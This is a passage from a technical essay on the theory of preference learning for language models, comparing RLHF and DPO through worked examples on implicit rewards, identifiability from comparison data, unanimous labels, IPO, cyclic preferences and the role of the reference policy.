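Another problem is that Nika and colleagues allow only policies whose weight vector θ has length at most B, but search for θ* among all weights in their proof. When φ = ψ, θ* is θ_ref + w/β, so unless w is zero, the length of θ* exceeds any fixed B once β is small enough. In the example with the halving reference policy, B = 5 excludes the optimum when β is below about 0.176. At β = 0.1, the optimum needs a weight of 9.31, and the best permitted policy has a weight of 5. That policy still gives C a probability of 0.993, so its responses are nearly as good. But it is a poor source of rewards, because the rewards recovered from its log-ratios put neighbouring responses 0.57 apart instead of 1. The appendix version of the lemma avoids this problem by assuming that the optimum belongs to the restricted class, which is much of what the lemma is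 supposed to prove.

### Reading the weights from the policy

When the policy and the reward share the same features, the expression for θ* rearranges to

w = β(θ* − θ_ref).

In the example, 1·(0.307 + 0.693) = 1, which is the correct weight. The formula needs the reference policy's weights as well as the optimal policy's, because θ* alone would give 0.307.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, derive the same formula in the opposite direction, by assuming that both the reference policy and the optimal policy are log-linear in φ. Subtracting the reference policy's log-probabilities from the optimal policy's then shows that the reward must be linear in φ, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. They use the formula to turn DPO into logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs.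 The inputs are the differences in features between the two responses, the outcome is which response the annotator chose, and the weights are β(θ* − θ_ref). Fitting a linear reward model is the same regression with weights w.

RLHF and DPO therefore choose the same policy in this setting. If the reward model's estimated weights are ŵ, RLHF's second stage gives the policy with weights θ_ref + ŵ/β, and DPO reaches those weights directly. This requires that both methods optimise exactly, that no limit on the weights affects the solution, and that the data give a single best estimate.

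### Weights that the policy leaves open

The formula may not give a unique w, because different weights can describe the same policy. Suppose that a direction v in feature space satisfies

v·( φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′) ) = 0

for every prompt x and every pair of responses y and y′. Adding v to θ then multiplies the numerators for all responses to a prompt by the same number, which normalisation cancels. Adding v to w adds a prompt-only shift to the reward. Neither change affects the policy, so the policy determines w only up to such directions.

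The two replies to the panicking user show how this can happen. The blunt reply has features (0, 0.25) for sympathy and length, and the sympathetic reply has (1, 0.5), so their difference is (1, 0.25). If these are the only possible replies to the only prompt, then v = (1, −4) is an undetermined direction. The earlier weights (1.5, −2) lead to the same policy as (1, 0), the weights for people who care about sympathy alone, because both give the sympathetic reply a reward 1 higher than the blunt one.

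Adding a third possible reply, blunt and 50 words long with features (0, 0.5), lets the optimal policy distinguish between the two sets of weights. With weights (1.5, −2), its reward is 0.5 lower than that of the short blunt reply, but with weights (1, 0) the two rewards are equal. In general, the optimal policy determines all of the weights when the feature differences, pooled across prompts, span the whole feature space.

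Some directions in weight space remain undetermined however many responses there are. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to that prompt. If φ₁ marks formal replies and φ₂ marks informal ones, and every reply is one or the other, then raising both weights by the same amount raises every reply's reward equally and leaves the differences unchanged.

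Zhou and colleagues resolve this by requiring the weights to add to zero. This works for the formal and informal markers, and more generally when the features add up to the same total for every response to a prompt and no other direction is undetermined. It is the wrong restriction for other features. It would exclude the weights (1.5, −2), which the three replies already determine, and with a single feature it would allow only a weight of zero. Choosing the shortest w that fits works for any set of features, and sets the component along every undetermined direction to zero.

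When w is uniquely determined, the formula gives absolute reward values, but their level depends on the assumption that the reward is w·φ with nothing added. In the one-feature example, the formula returns w = 1, and therefore rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Adding a prompt-only shift to these rewards would change neither the policy nor the comparisons, so neither can be used to test the assumption.

### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

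So far the optimal policy has been available exactly. Nika and colleagues ask how much is lost when a developer has only n comparisons. They measure the loss as the true reward that the learned policy gives up compared with the best possible policy, without any KL penalty. For d_R reward features and d_P policy features, they report that

- RLHF loses an amount of order √(d_R/n), plus a regularisation term;
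- DPO loses an amount of order d_P/(βn), plus a regularisation term.

With 100 features of each kind and 10,000 comparisons, the RLHF rate is 0.1. The DPO rate is 0.01 at β = 1, 0.1 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.01. These figures ignore constants, so they show how the rates change but not how large the losses would be.

The results assume finitely many prompts and responses, a linear reward between 0 and 1, choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and exact optimisation. For DPO, they also assume the conditions of Lemma 4.1 and a large enough n. The constant for RLHF grows exponentially with the largest allowed reward weights, because annotators who almost always make the same choice reveal little about the size of the reward difference.

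Both rates also include a factor for how well the comparisons cover the features. If the compared responses never differ in some direction, this factor can be as large as 1/√λ, where λ is a small positive number that the analysis adds to keep the factor finite. With λ of order 1/n, the factor grows like √n and cancels the improvement in the RLHF rate. This growth reflects a real gap in the data if the feature varies between responses but not between the compared ones. It is a flaw in the bound if the feature depends only on the prompt, because the policy does not need that feature's weight.

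The regularisation term is the part of the loss that comes from optimising a penalised objective instead of the reward itself. Nika and colleagues set it aside when they compare the two methods, but it can be much larger than the rest of the loss. With the halving reference policy and β = 1, the best policy always gives C and has an expected reward of 2, while the KL-regularised optimum has an expected reward of 1.20. Unlimited data would not remove this gap of 0.80. Their upper bound on the term is β times the difference between the best policy's divergence from the reference policy and the learned policy's. The bound shrinks as β falls, but DPO's other term grows. They suggest setting β to about √(d_P/n) for DPO, which makes its rate √(d_P/n).

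At this β the two rates differ only in the number of features. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better when the reward has far fewer features than the policy, and also when there are fewer comparisons than features, which they describe as usual for language models. The second conclusion is weak. When n is smaller than d_R, √(d_R/n) is greater than 1, so the bound is uninformative apart from constants, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no policy can lose more than 1.

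Nika and colleagues also suggest that RLHF can avoid the regularisation term by setting β to about zero, because RLHF's rate doesn't depend on β. But their proof for RLHF requires the optimal policy for the learned reward to belong to the log-linear class. At very small β, that policy would need a θ longer than the limit allows.

### Why the rates differ

With shared features, the two methods choose the same policy, so neither can be faster than the other. This holds even though d/(βn) falls faster than √(d/n) at a fixed β, which seems to favour DPO when data are plentiful.

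The explanation lies in what the rates measure. DPO's rate describes the shortfall in the KL-regularised objective, which the identity in the previous section gives as β·KL(π‖π*). Near the optimum this shortfall depends on the square of the error in the weights, as height does near the top of a smooth hill. The true reward is not at its maximum there, so its loss is proportional to the error itself. With the halving reference policy, a true weight of 1 and β = 1:

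| Estimated weight | True reward lost relative to π* | Shortfall in the regularised objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.130 | 0.0131 |
| 0.9 | 0.064 | 0.0032 |

Halving the error in the estimated weights halves the loss of true reward but divides the shortfall by four. The error shrinks like 1/√n, so the loss of true reward shrinks at the same rate and the shortfall shrinks like 1/n. For RLHF, Nika and colleagues bound the shortfall without using its curvature, which gives the slower 1/√n rate. The lower bound they cite for RLHF is on lost true reward, and it applies to any method that learns from the same comparisons, including DPO. DPO's faster rate is compatible with this bound only because of the regularisation term.

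Zhou and colleagues measure how much true reward DPO loses relative to the KL-regularised optimum, and find a rate of √(d/n) when the preference labels are noiseless. Their bound also contains a factor of roughly 1/β, which enters through the size of the policy's weights. In their analysis, the important difference between DPO and RLHF is which policies the comparisons must cover. The cautious version of RLHF they study evaluates each policy under the least favourable reward consistent with the data, and needs coverage only of the policy it is compared against. Their bound for DPO requires coverage of every policy in the class, which is usually a much stronger requirement.

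The DPO rate that Nika and colleagues report, d/(βn), has the right power of β, but a theorem quoted in their proof has the wrong one. The proof multiplies the squared error in θ by β, and it takes that squared error from a theorem that they quote as giving d/(βn), so the product would be d/n. By the weight formula, an error in w becomes an error 1/β times as large in θ. The squared error in w is of order d/n, so the squared error in θ is of order d/(β²n), and multiplying by β gives the reported rate.

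Nika and colleagues also analyse gradient descent, without assuming exact optimisation. At each step, the extra error in their bounds is multiplied by 1 − 1/n for the reward model and by 1 − β/n for DPO. With shared features, a small β does not slow DPO's training, although the second factor suggests that it does, provided that DPO uses their recommended step size, which is proportional to 1/β². Each step then changes β(θ − θ_ref) exactly as a step of fixed size changes w in the reward model.

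### Rewards that are not linear in the features

If no weighted sum of the reward features equals the true reward, a linear reward model is wrong even with unlimited data. Let ε be the largest error of the best linear approximation on any prompt and response. Nika and colleagues show that this error adds at most 2ε to their bound on RLHF's loss. Their bound for DPO instead gains the smaller of 2ε and a term of order β·KL(π_θ*‖π*), where π_θ* is the best log-linear approximation to the optimal policy π*. They argue that lowering β as the data grow can make DPO's extra term vanish, provided the KL divergence stays bounded.

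That condition often fails, because a log-linear policy may be unable to match π* as it concentrates on the best response. For example, suppose responses A, B and C have policy features 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 1 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. No log-linear policy gives B a probability above one third, since raising θ from zero favours C and lowering it favours A. The best log-linear policy is the uniform policy at every β.

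| β | KL(π_θ*‖π*) | β·KL(π_θ*‖π*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 5.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 65.6 | 0.66 |

As β decreases, the extra term grows and approaches two thirds, the true reward that the log-linear class cannot reach. The hidden constant is a further difficulty because, in the appendix, it includes a factor of exp(2B) and the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for a language model.

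DPO has an advantage when the policy features are richer than the reward features. Suppose that people care about sympathy and length, the reward model measures only length, and the policy can adjust both. With a log-linear reference policy, the optimum is then log-linear in the policy features even though the true reward is not linear in the reward model's single feature. Given enough comparisons, DPO can learn both weights, while RLHF optimises a reward that leaves out sympathy. In the main text of their section on non-linear rewards, Nika and colleagues assume that the optimum is log-linear, as it is here, but they do not assume this in the appendix proof. When the optimum is log-linear, π_θ* equals π* and DPO's extra term is zero at every β, so there is no need to lower β.

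The advantage can also reverse if the reward model has features that the policy lacks. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two gaps between the methods. One exists even under exact optimisation, where the relative capacities of the reward and policy classes matter, and the other arises with finite samples.

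## Reading the reward back from preference comparisons

Developers who train on comparisons have neither the true reward nor the optimal policy. They have a record of which response people chose from each pair. DPO gets from this record to a reward through the exponential formula, solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The developer can again choose any policy at all, and the reference policy gives every response positive probability. (Using the wrong reference policy causes separate errors, which the next section covers.)

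### From the formula to the DPO loss

The Bradley–Terry model predicts a choice from the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β·log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β·log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β·log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

This disposes of the sum over an astronomical number of responses that made the formula hard to use. What remains unknown is π*. Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy π in its place and look for the π that makes the recorded choices most probable. With y_w for the response that the annotator chose and y_l for the one that lost, the loss is

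L(π) = −E[ log σ( β·log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β·log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ],

where the average runs over the recorded comparisons. This is the usual loss for a Bradley–Terry reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. Since every policy with the same possible responses as the reference policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, a search over policies is also a search over rewards.

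Training normally starts from the reference policy, where both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every comparison is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, so that the log-ratios differ by log 4. At β = 1, the model predicts the recorded choice with probability 0.80, and the loss falls to 0.223. At β = 0.1, the same change gives a probability of only 0.53 and a loss of 0.626, so the policy has to move much further to fit the same data.

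Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. In the example at β = 1, this weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry by building a ranking from the top down, choosing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. A term that depends only on the prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator of each choice probability by the same factor, so Z also cancels here.

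### One reward from each class

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Preference comparisons can at best identify a reward's equivalence class.

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response positive probability, then every class contains an implicit reward, meaning one of the form β·log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β·log Z(x) from any member r of the class keeps it in the class, because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. By the inverted formula, the result is β times the log-ratio of r's optimal policy to the reference policy.

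There is only one such reward in each class. If two of them differed by f(x), their policies would satisfy π′(y|x) = π(y|x)·exp(f(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities add to one, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. The implicit reward is therefore the member of the class whose own partition function equals one:

Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) = 1.

In the three-response example at β = 1, Z was 2.793 and log Z is 1.027.

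| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimal probability divided by reference probability | 0.358 | 0.973 | 2.645 |
| Implicit reward | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |

All the differences are correct, but every value is too low by 1.027. A response has an implicit reward of zero when its probability has not changed, whether or not people like it. B has a true reward of 1 but a slightly negative implicit reward. At β = 0.5, the shift would be 1.306 and the three implicit rewards would be −1.306, −0.306 and 0.694.

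The shift matters when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose another prompt has the same three reference probabilities and true rewards of 10, 11 and 12. Its implicit rewards are again −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Ranking by implicit reward would put C on the original prompt above A on the new one, although their true rewards are 2 and 10.

Another mistake is to rank responses by the policy's probabilities alone, without comparing them to the reference policy's. At β = 10 the optimal policy was (0.465, 0.308, 0.227), so the worst response was still about twice as likely as the best one. The log-ratios, multiplied by β, still recover the right order and the reward difference of 2 between C and A. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They measure success by contextual preference accuracy, which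 is how often the policy gives the preferred response higher odds against the other response than the reference policy does. A policy can score perfectly on this measure and still usually give the worse response.

Theorem 1 guarantees that an unrestricted policy can represent the right class, but whether the comparisons identify that class depends on the data.

### What fixes the scale

The policy alone determines only r/β. For example, the policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) is optimal for rewards 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1 and for rewards 0, 5 and 10 at β = 5.

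Comparisons supply the missing scale, because the log of the odds of a choice gives the reward difference. Given enough of them, DPO arrives at the same reward differences whatever β the developer picks, and adjusts the policy to match:

| β in training | Optimal policy | Log-ratio of C minus log-ratio of A | The same, times β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) | 4 | 2 |
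| 0.1 | (below 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9999) | 20 | 2 |

Recovering the reward therefore requires the β used in training. If the policy was trained with β = 0.1 but the calculation uses β = 1, the reward difference between C and A comes out as 20 instead of the true 2. A difference of 20 would mean that people almost never choose A over C, when they actually choose it about 12% of the time.

This scale is in log-odds, which depend on both how much better people find one response and how consistently they choose. Suppose a hurried group of annotators has the same tastes but chooses as if every difference were half as large. B then beats A 62% of the time, and DPO recovers rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. However many comparisons we collected from that group alone, we could not tell whether its members have weaker preferences or pay less attention.

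### Pairs that no chain of comparisons connects

These results assume that the comparisons determine every reward difference within a prompt. Suppose instead that a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, and annotators compare only A with B and C with D. The reference policy gives each response 0.25, β is 1, and the first response of each pair wins 73% of the time. The DPO loss then depends only on the odds of A against B and the odds of C against D. It is the same for all of these policies:

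| True rewards of A, B, C, D | Optimal policy | Total for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | (0.366, 0.134, 0.366, 0.134) | 0.500 |
| 1, 0, 3, 2 | (0.087, 0.032, 0.644, 0.237) | 0.119 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | (0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032) | 0.881 |

Any other split between the two pairs fits equally well. More labels on the same pairs would determine the difference within each pair more precisely but would not constrain the split.

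In practice, the optimiser determines which of these policies training ends at. Suppose A beats B 99 times in 100, while C and D each win half of their comparisons. If each response has its own adjustable log-score and gradient descent starts from the reference policy, each step raises A's score by as much as it lowers B's, and leaves C's and D's scores unchanged once they are tied. The final probabilities of A, B, C and D are about 0.826, 0.008, 0.083 and 0.083. C's probability has fallen by two thirds, even though C was never compared with A or B.

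Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, describe such data with a comparison graph, with a dot for every response and a line between any two that annotators have compared. If the graph has separate parts, no number of comparisons within those parts can settle how they rank against each other. Bong and Rinaldo conclude that the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist in this case. For the example above, it would be more exact to say that infinitely many estimates exist.

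A single extra pair, such as B and C, joins the two parts. The difference between A and D is then the sum of the differences between A and B, B and C, and C and D. In general, connecting k responses takes at least k − 1 compared pairs. But errors add up along a chain. With 100 comparisons on each pair and a true difference of 1 between neighbours, the standard error is about 0.23 for neighbours and 0.39 for A against D.

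The prompt-only shift arises for the same reason. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons connects different prompts, and the comparisons don't determine the overall level of each prompt's rewards.

Assumptions about the reward can make up for missing comparisons. If the reward is w·φ, comparing A with B provides information about w, which also determines the difference between A and C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of connectivity that applies with or without such assumptions. For any two candidate rewards from the class under consideration, their disagreement about the differences in the compared pairs is divided by their disagreement across the responses that matter at test time. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates.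 It is zero when two candidates agree on every comparison but disagree elsewhere. If the rewards are unrestricted, it is a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is positive when the feature differences span the feature space.

Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for four public preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear reward on 10,000 pairs, using fixed internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, as features. They tested all four rewards on UltraFeedback comparisons labelled by another reward model.

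| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with mostly safety-related comparisons have low connectivity to this test and the lowest accuracy on it, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. The datasets also differ in subject matter and in who labelled them, so four rows are weak evidence that connectivity explains the ranking.

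### Responses that nobody compared

For a language model the commonest gap is simpler, because nearly all possible responses to a prompt appear in no comparison. Take three responses with reference probabilities of one third each, and let annotators compare only A and B, with A winning 73% of the time. At β = 1 the loss is the same for every policy of the form

( 0.731·(1 − c), 0.269·(1 − c), c ),

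whatever the probability c of the third response. If c is 0.98, the policy almost always gives a response that nobody has judged. Both A and B have become far less likely than under the reference policy, and the loss is still at its minimum.

The implicit reward of C is then log(3c), which can take any value below about 1.10. For every such value, the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B is correct.

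Ranking data have the same limitation. Yamashita and colleagues train on programs checked by several automatic tests. One program ranks above another only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. They consider three programs where this rule ranks the first above the third but doesn't rank the second against either. Summing the probabilities of all rankings consistent with the known comparison gives exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₃)), where s₁ and s₃ are the implicit rewards of the first and third programs. This doesn't depend on the second program's implicit reward.

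RLHF also has no label for an unseen response, but its second stage applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy itself produces. If the reward model's scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 1, the exact optimum can multiply an unseen response's probability by at most e. The DPO loss contains the reference policy only in the log-ratios of compared responses, so it has no term that limits C. This agrees with the result of Zhou and colleagues in the previous section, whose bound for DPO requires data covering every policy in the class. Coverage is not sufficient when the policy class is too small, as a later example shows.

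### Labels that all go the same way

Now suppose that annotators compare A and B ten times and A wins nine. The loss on these ten comparisons, as a function of the reward difference d, is

9·log(1 + exp(−d)) + log(1 + exp(d)).

The DPO loss is smallest at d = log 9, or about 2.20. At that minimum, DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by about 3.5 billion when β = 0.1, by 9 when β = 1, and by about 1.25 when β = 10. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference, which is the direction of effect the KL penalty is meant to have.

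If A wins all ten, the loss becomes 10·log(1 + exp(−d)), which keeps decreasing as d increases, so the best d is infinite. The policy's log-ratio difference, d/β, is then also infinite for any β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified as a weakness of DPO that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty. This can happen even when people's real preferences are not certain, because a small sample can be unanimous. A single comparison always is, and if people prefer A 80% of the time, A wins all of three comparisons about half the time and all of ten about 11% of the time.

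In practice, the difference d stays finite because training stops. As d grows, the gradient shrinks like exp(−d), and under plain gradient descent each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds only about 2.3 to d. The implicit reward therefore depends on how long training lasted as well as on what people prefer.

Unanimous labels on a pair do not always cause the problem. The exact condition goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957, and Bong and Rinaldo restate it. A unique finite estimate exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. Equivalently, however one divides the responses into two groups, some response in the first group has beaten one in the second.

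| Recorded comparisons | Best-fitting rewards |
|---|---|
| A beats B 9 times in 10 | A ahead by 2.20 |
| A beats B 10 times in 10 | A ahead by an infinite amount |
| A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each | Infinite differences; the policy tends to A alone |
| A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each | All equal; the policy stays at the reference |
| A beats B and C beats D, 9 times in 10 each | Finite within each pair, free between pairs |

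The cycle in the fourth row has a finite estimate even though every label is one-sided. A simpler condition, given in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), is that the comparisons form a connected graph and each response in every compared pair has beaten the other at least once. This condition guarantees a finite estimate, but the cycle shows that it isn't necessary.

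Ford's condition is easier to meet when many comparisons share the same responses. Bong and Rinaldo prove an upper bound on the chance that it fails. By their bound, that chance is at most 20% for 100 responses whose true rewards differ by at most 2, with each of the 4,950 pairs compared once.

Preference datasets for language models usually have only one comparison per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, which has 170,000 dialogues that each end in one pair of responses and one label. An unrestricted policy could fit each dialogue separately, and the best fit to every label would then be an infinite reward difference between the two responses. Any finite difference that a network learns from such data comes from sharing parameters across prompts, explicit regularisation, or early stopping.

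Their film-review experiment has the same feature. They sampled four completions for each of 25,000 review openings, formed all six pairs, and labelled the completion with the higher classifier score in each pair as the winner. The best of the four wins all its comparisons, so an exact fit would need infinite reward differences. The labels depended only on the ranking by classifier score, so the experiment could not have recovered the size of the differences, however well DPO worked.

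Unanimous labels also push a reward model towards infinite reward differences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected than DPO in practice because developers regularise the reward model and underfit it. The rewards then stay moderate, so the KL penalty still has some effect in the second stage. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, though early stopping can have a similar effect.

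### IPO: a bounded target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO). They start from a general objective with the same KL penalty, which rewards a response according to Ψ(p), where p is its probability of beating another response and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ converts probabilities to log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the one that RLHF and DPO seek. The infinite differences arise because log-odds have no upper limit. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, so a response's reward is its average win rate against the responses in the comparison data, which lies between 0 and 1.

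The loss for one comparison is proportional to

( log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )².

DPO always gains from widening the gap between the two log-ratios. IPO has a target of 1/(2β) for it and penalises overshooting. When the same pair has wins in both directions, the targets pull in opposite directions and the best gap is their average. For two responses with equal reference probabilities, and β = 1 for both methods:

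| Record of A against B | DPO: implicit reward difference | DPO: probability of A | IPO: implicit reward difference | IPO: probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wins in 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 in 10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 9 in 10 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 10 in 10 | infinite | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The same β is a stronger penalty in IPO because win rates vary less than log-odds. With unanimous labels, IPO's probability of A is σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.99 at β = 0.1 and 0.51 at β = 10, so the developer can still use β to control how far the policy moves.

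Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in a small simulation with three responses. Each pair was compared once, and A beat B and C, while B beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. At every penalty strength they tried, DPO ended with a policy that always gave A, whereas IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. In a second case, they report that DPO drives the probability of C, which never won, to zero. DPO does this to a response that loses all its comparisons, but the dataset printed for this case contains only one win for A over B and one for B over A. Because C does not appear in it, neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss depends on C's probability, and the printed data cannot produce the reported result.

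IPO gets finite answers by estimating differences in average win rate instead of differences in reward. In the earlier example, A, B and C have true rewards 0, 1 and 2. If the compared responses come from the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their average win rates under the Bradley–Terry model are 0.354, 0.569 and 0.760. IPO's log-ratios therefore put B ahead of A by 0.215 and C ahead of B by 0.190, although the true differences are equal. The ranking is always correct when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because a higher reward means a higher win rate against any response, but the sizes of the differences depend on which responses the data contain.

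IPO also does not solve the problem of missing comparisons. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which annotators see only two of three responses, and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. They prove that the solution is unique when the compared responses come from a distribution that covers everything the reference policy can produce. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the more general point that the DPO and IPO losses keep the ratio between two responses' probabilities near its reference value, but do not keep the probabilities themselves near theirs.

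### Preferences that no reward fits

Even complete, plentiful and varied comparisons may not match any reward, because reward differences have to add up. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1, then A's must exceed C's by 2. Wills and colleagues turn this into a test by adding the log-odds of A beating B, of B beating C and of C beating A. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when this sum is zero for every three responses.

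Cyclic preferences fail the test that log-odds sum to zero around a cycle. If one third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then each annotator is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by two votes to one. Each of the three log-odds is log 2, so they sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

Preferences with a clear order can also fail to fit any single reward under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half of the annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half choose at random. Each group follows the model on its own. In the pooled data, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. With a single reward, the first two figures would require A to beat C 83% of the time. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 0.55, but a single reward would make them sum to zero.

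Pukdee and colleagues show that if one process generates the winning responses and another independently generates the losing ones, the Bradley–Terry model holds automatically. The reward is then log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of a response under the winning and losing processes. This has the same form as DPO's implicit reward at β = 1. They warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit when someone produces the winning response by editing the losing one, since the two are then far from independent.

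When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO returns the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each compared pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. In a simulation with preferences that no reward fits, the learned reward approached the best approximation as the data grew. After 131,072 comparisons, its predicted probabilities were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the preferences followed the model.

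Because of the weights, the choice of pairs can change the recovered reward when nobody's preferences have changed. The cyclic example shows how far this can go:

| Pairs that annotators compare | Recovered order | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | All equal | – | – |
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C 80% of the time | 33% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B beats A 80% of the time | 33% |
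| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | C beats B 80% of the time | 33% |

Suppose the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. At the minimum of the DPO loss, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, since otherwise a small change in its reward would reduce the loss. A response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average win rate. An unrestricted DPO policy therefore ranks responses by average win rate, as IPO does, even when the Bradley–Terry model is false.

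This result conflicts with another simulation by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, which has four responses and a uniform reference policy. The first response beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the others 75% of the time. The fourth beats every other response 75% of the time. The researchers report that at a penalty of 0.1 DPO favours the first response and IPO favours the fourth, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% figure. But against the other three responses, the first wins about 50% of the time on average and the fourth wins 75%. If all pairs are equally frequent, the policy that exactly minimises the DPO loss also favours the fourth. The reported difference probably comes from the sampling or the optimisation.

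A larger model does not remove the misfit. Wills and colleagues take the gap between the lowest loss DPO can reach and the loss from predicting the choices perfectly, and split it into a part that shrinks as the network grows and a part that depends only on the preferences. They bound the second part using the average squared sum of log-odds around a random triangle. For the cyclic example, with both responses drawn uniformly and independently, this average is 0.96. The bounds then put the second part between about 0.018 and 0.040, and its exact value is 0.038. The lower bound holds only when choice probabilities and predictions are bounded away from 0 and 1, and the analysis excludes unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite.

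RLHF has the same problem, because its reward model relies on the same approximation. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the reward model's loss has a minimum at finite rewards and both methods optimise exactly.

Wills and colleagues suggest estimating the triangle sums from data to detect violations of the Bradley–Terry model. This requires repeated comparisons among at least three responses to the same prompt. Data with only one pair per prompt, like the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, contain no triangles. An unrestricted reward can match any choice probabilities on such data, so a good fit is no evidence that the Bradley–Terry model is right.

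## Changing the reference policy

DPO's implicit reward compares the trained policy with its reference policy. Someone who downloads a published model may have only the trained policy, or may not know which earlier version served as the reference. Without the reference, the trained policy is compatible with every reward.

To see why, take finitely many responses, a policy π that gives each of them positive probability, and any finite rewards r. Choose the reference policy

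π_ref(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp( −r(x,y)/β ) / N(x),

where N(x) makes the probabilities add to one. Putting this reference into the exponential formula returns π, because the two exponentials cancel, so π is optimal for r. Conversely, π is optimal for its own implicit reward under any reference with full support (positive probability on every response). The policy (0.394, 0.319, 0.287) over responses A, B and C, for example, is optimal at β = 1 in all of these cases:

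| Reference policy | Rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0, 0.3, 0.6 |
| (0.394, 0.319, 0.287) | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0.292, 0.320, 0.388) | 0, −0.3, −0.6 |

The same policy could therefore result from training on data from people who like C best, people who have no preference, or people who like A best.

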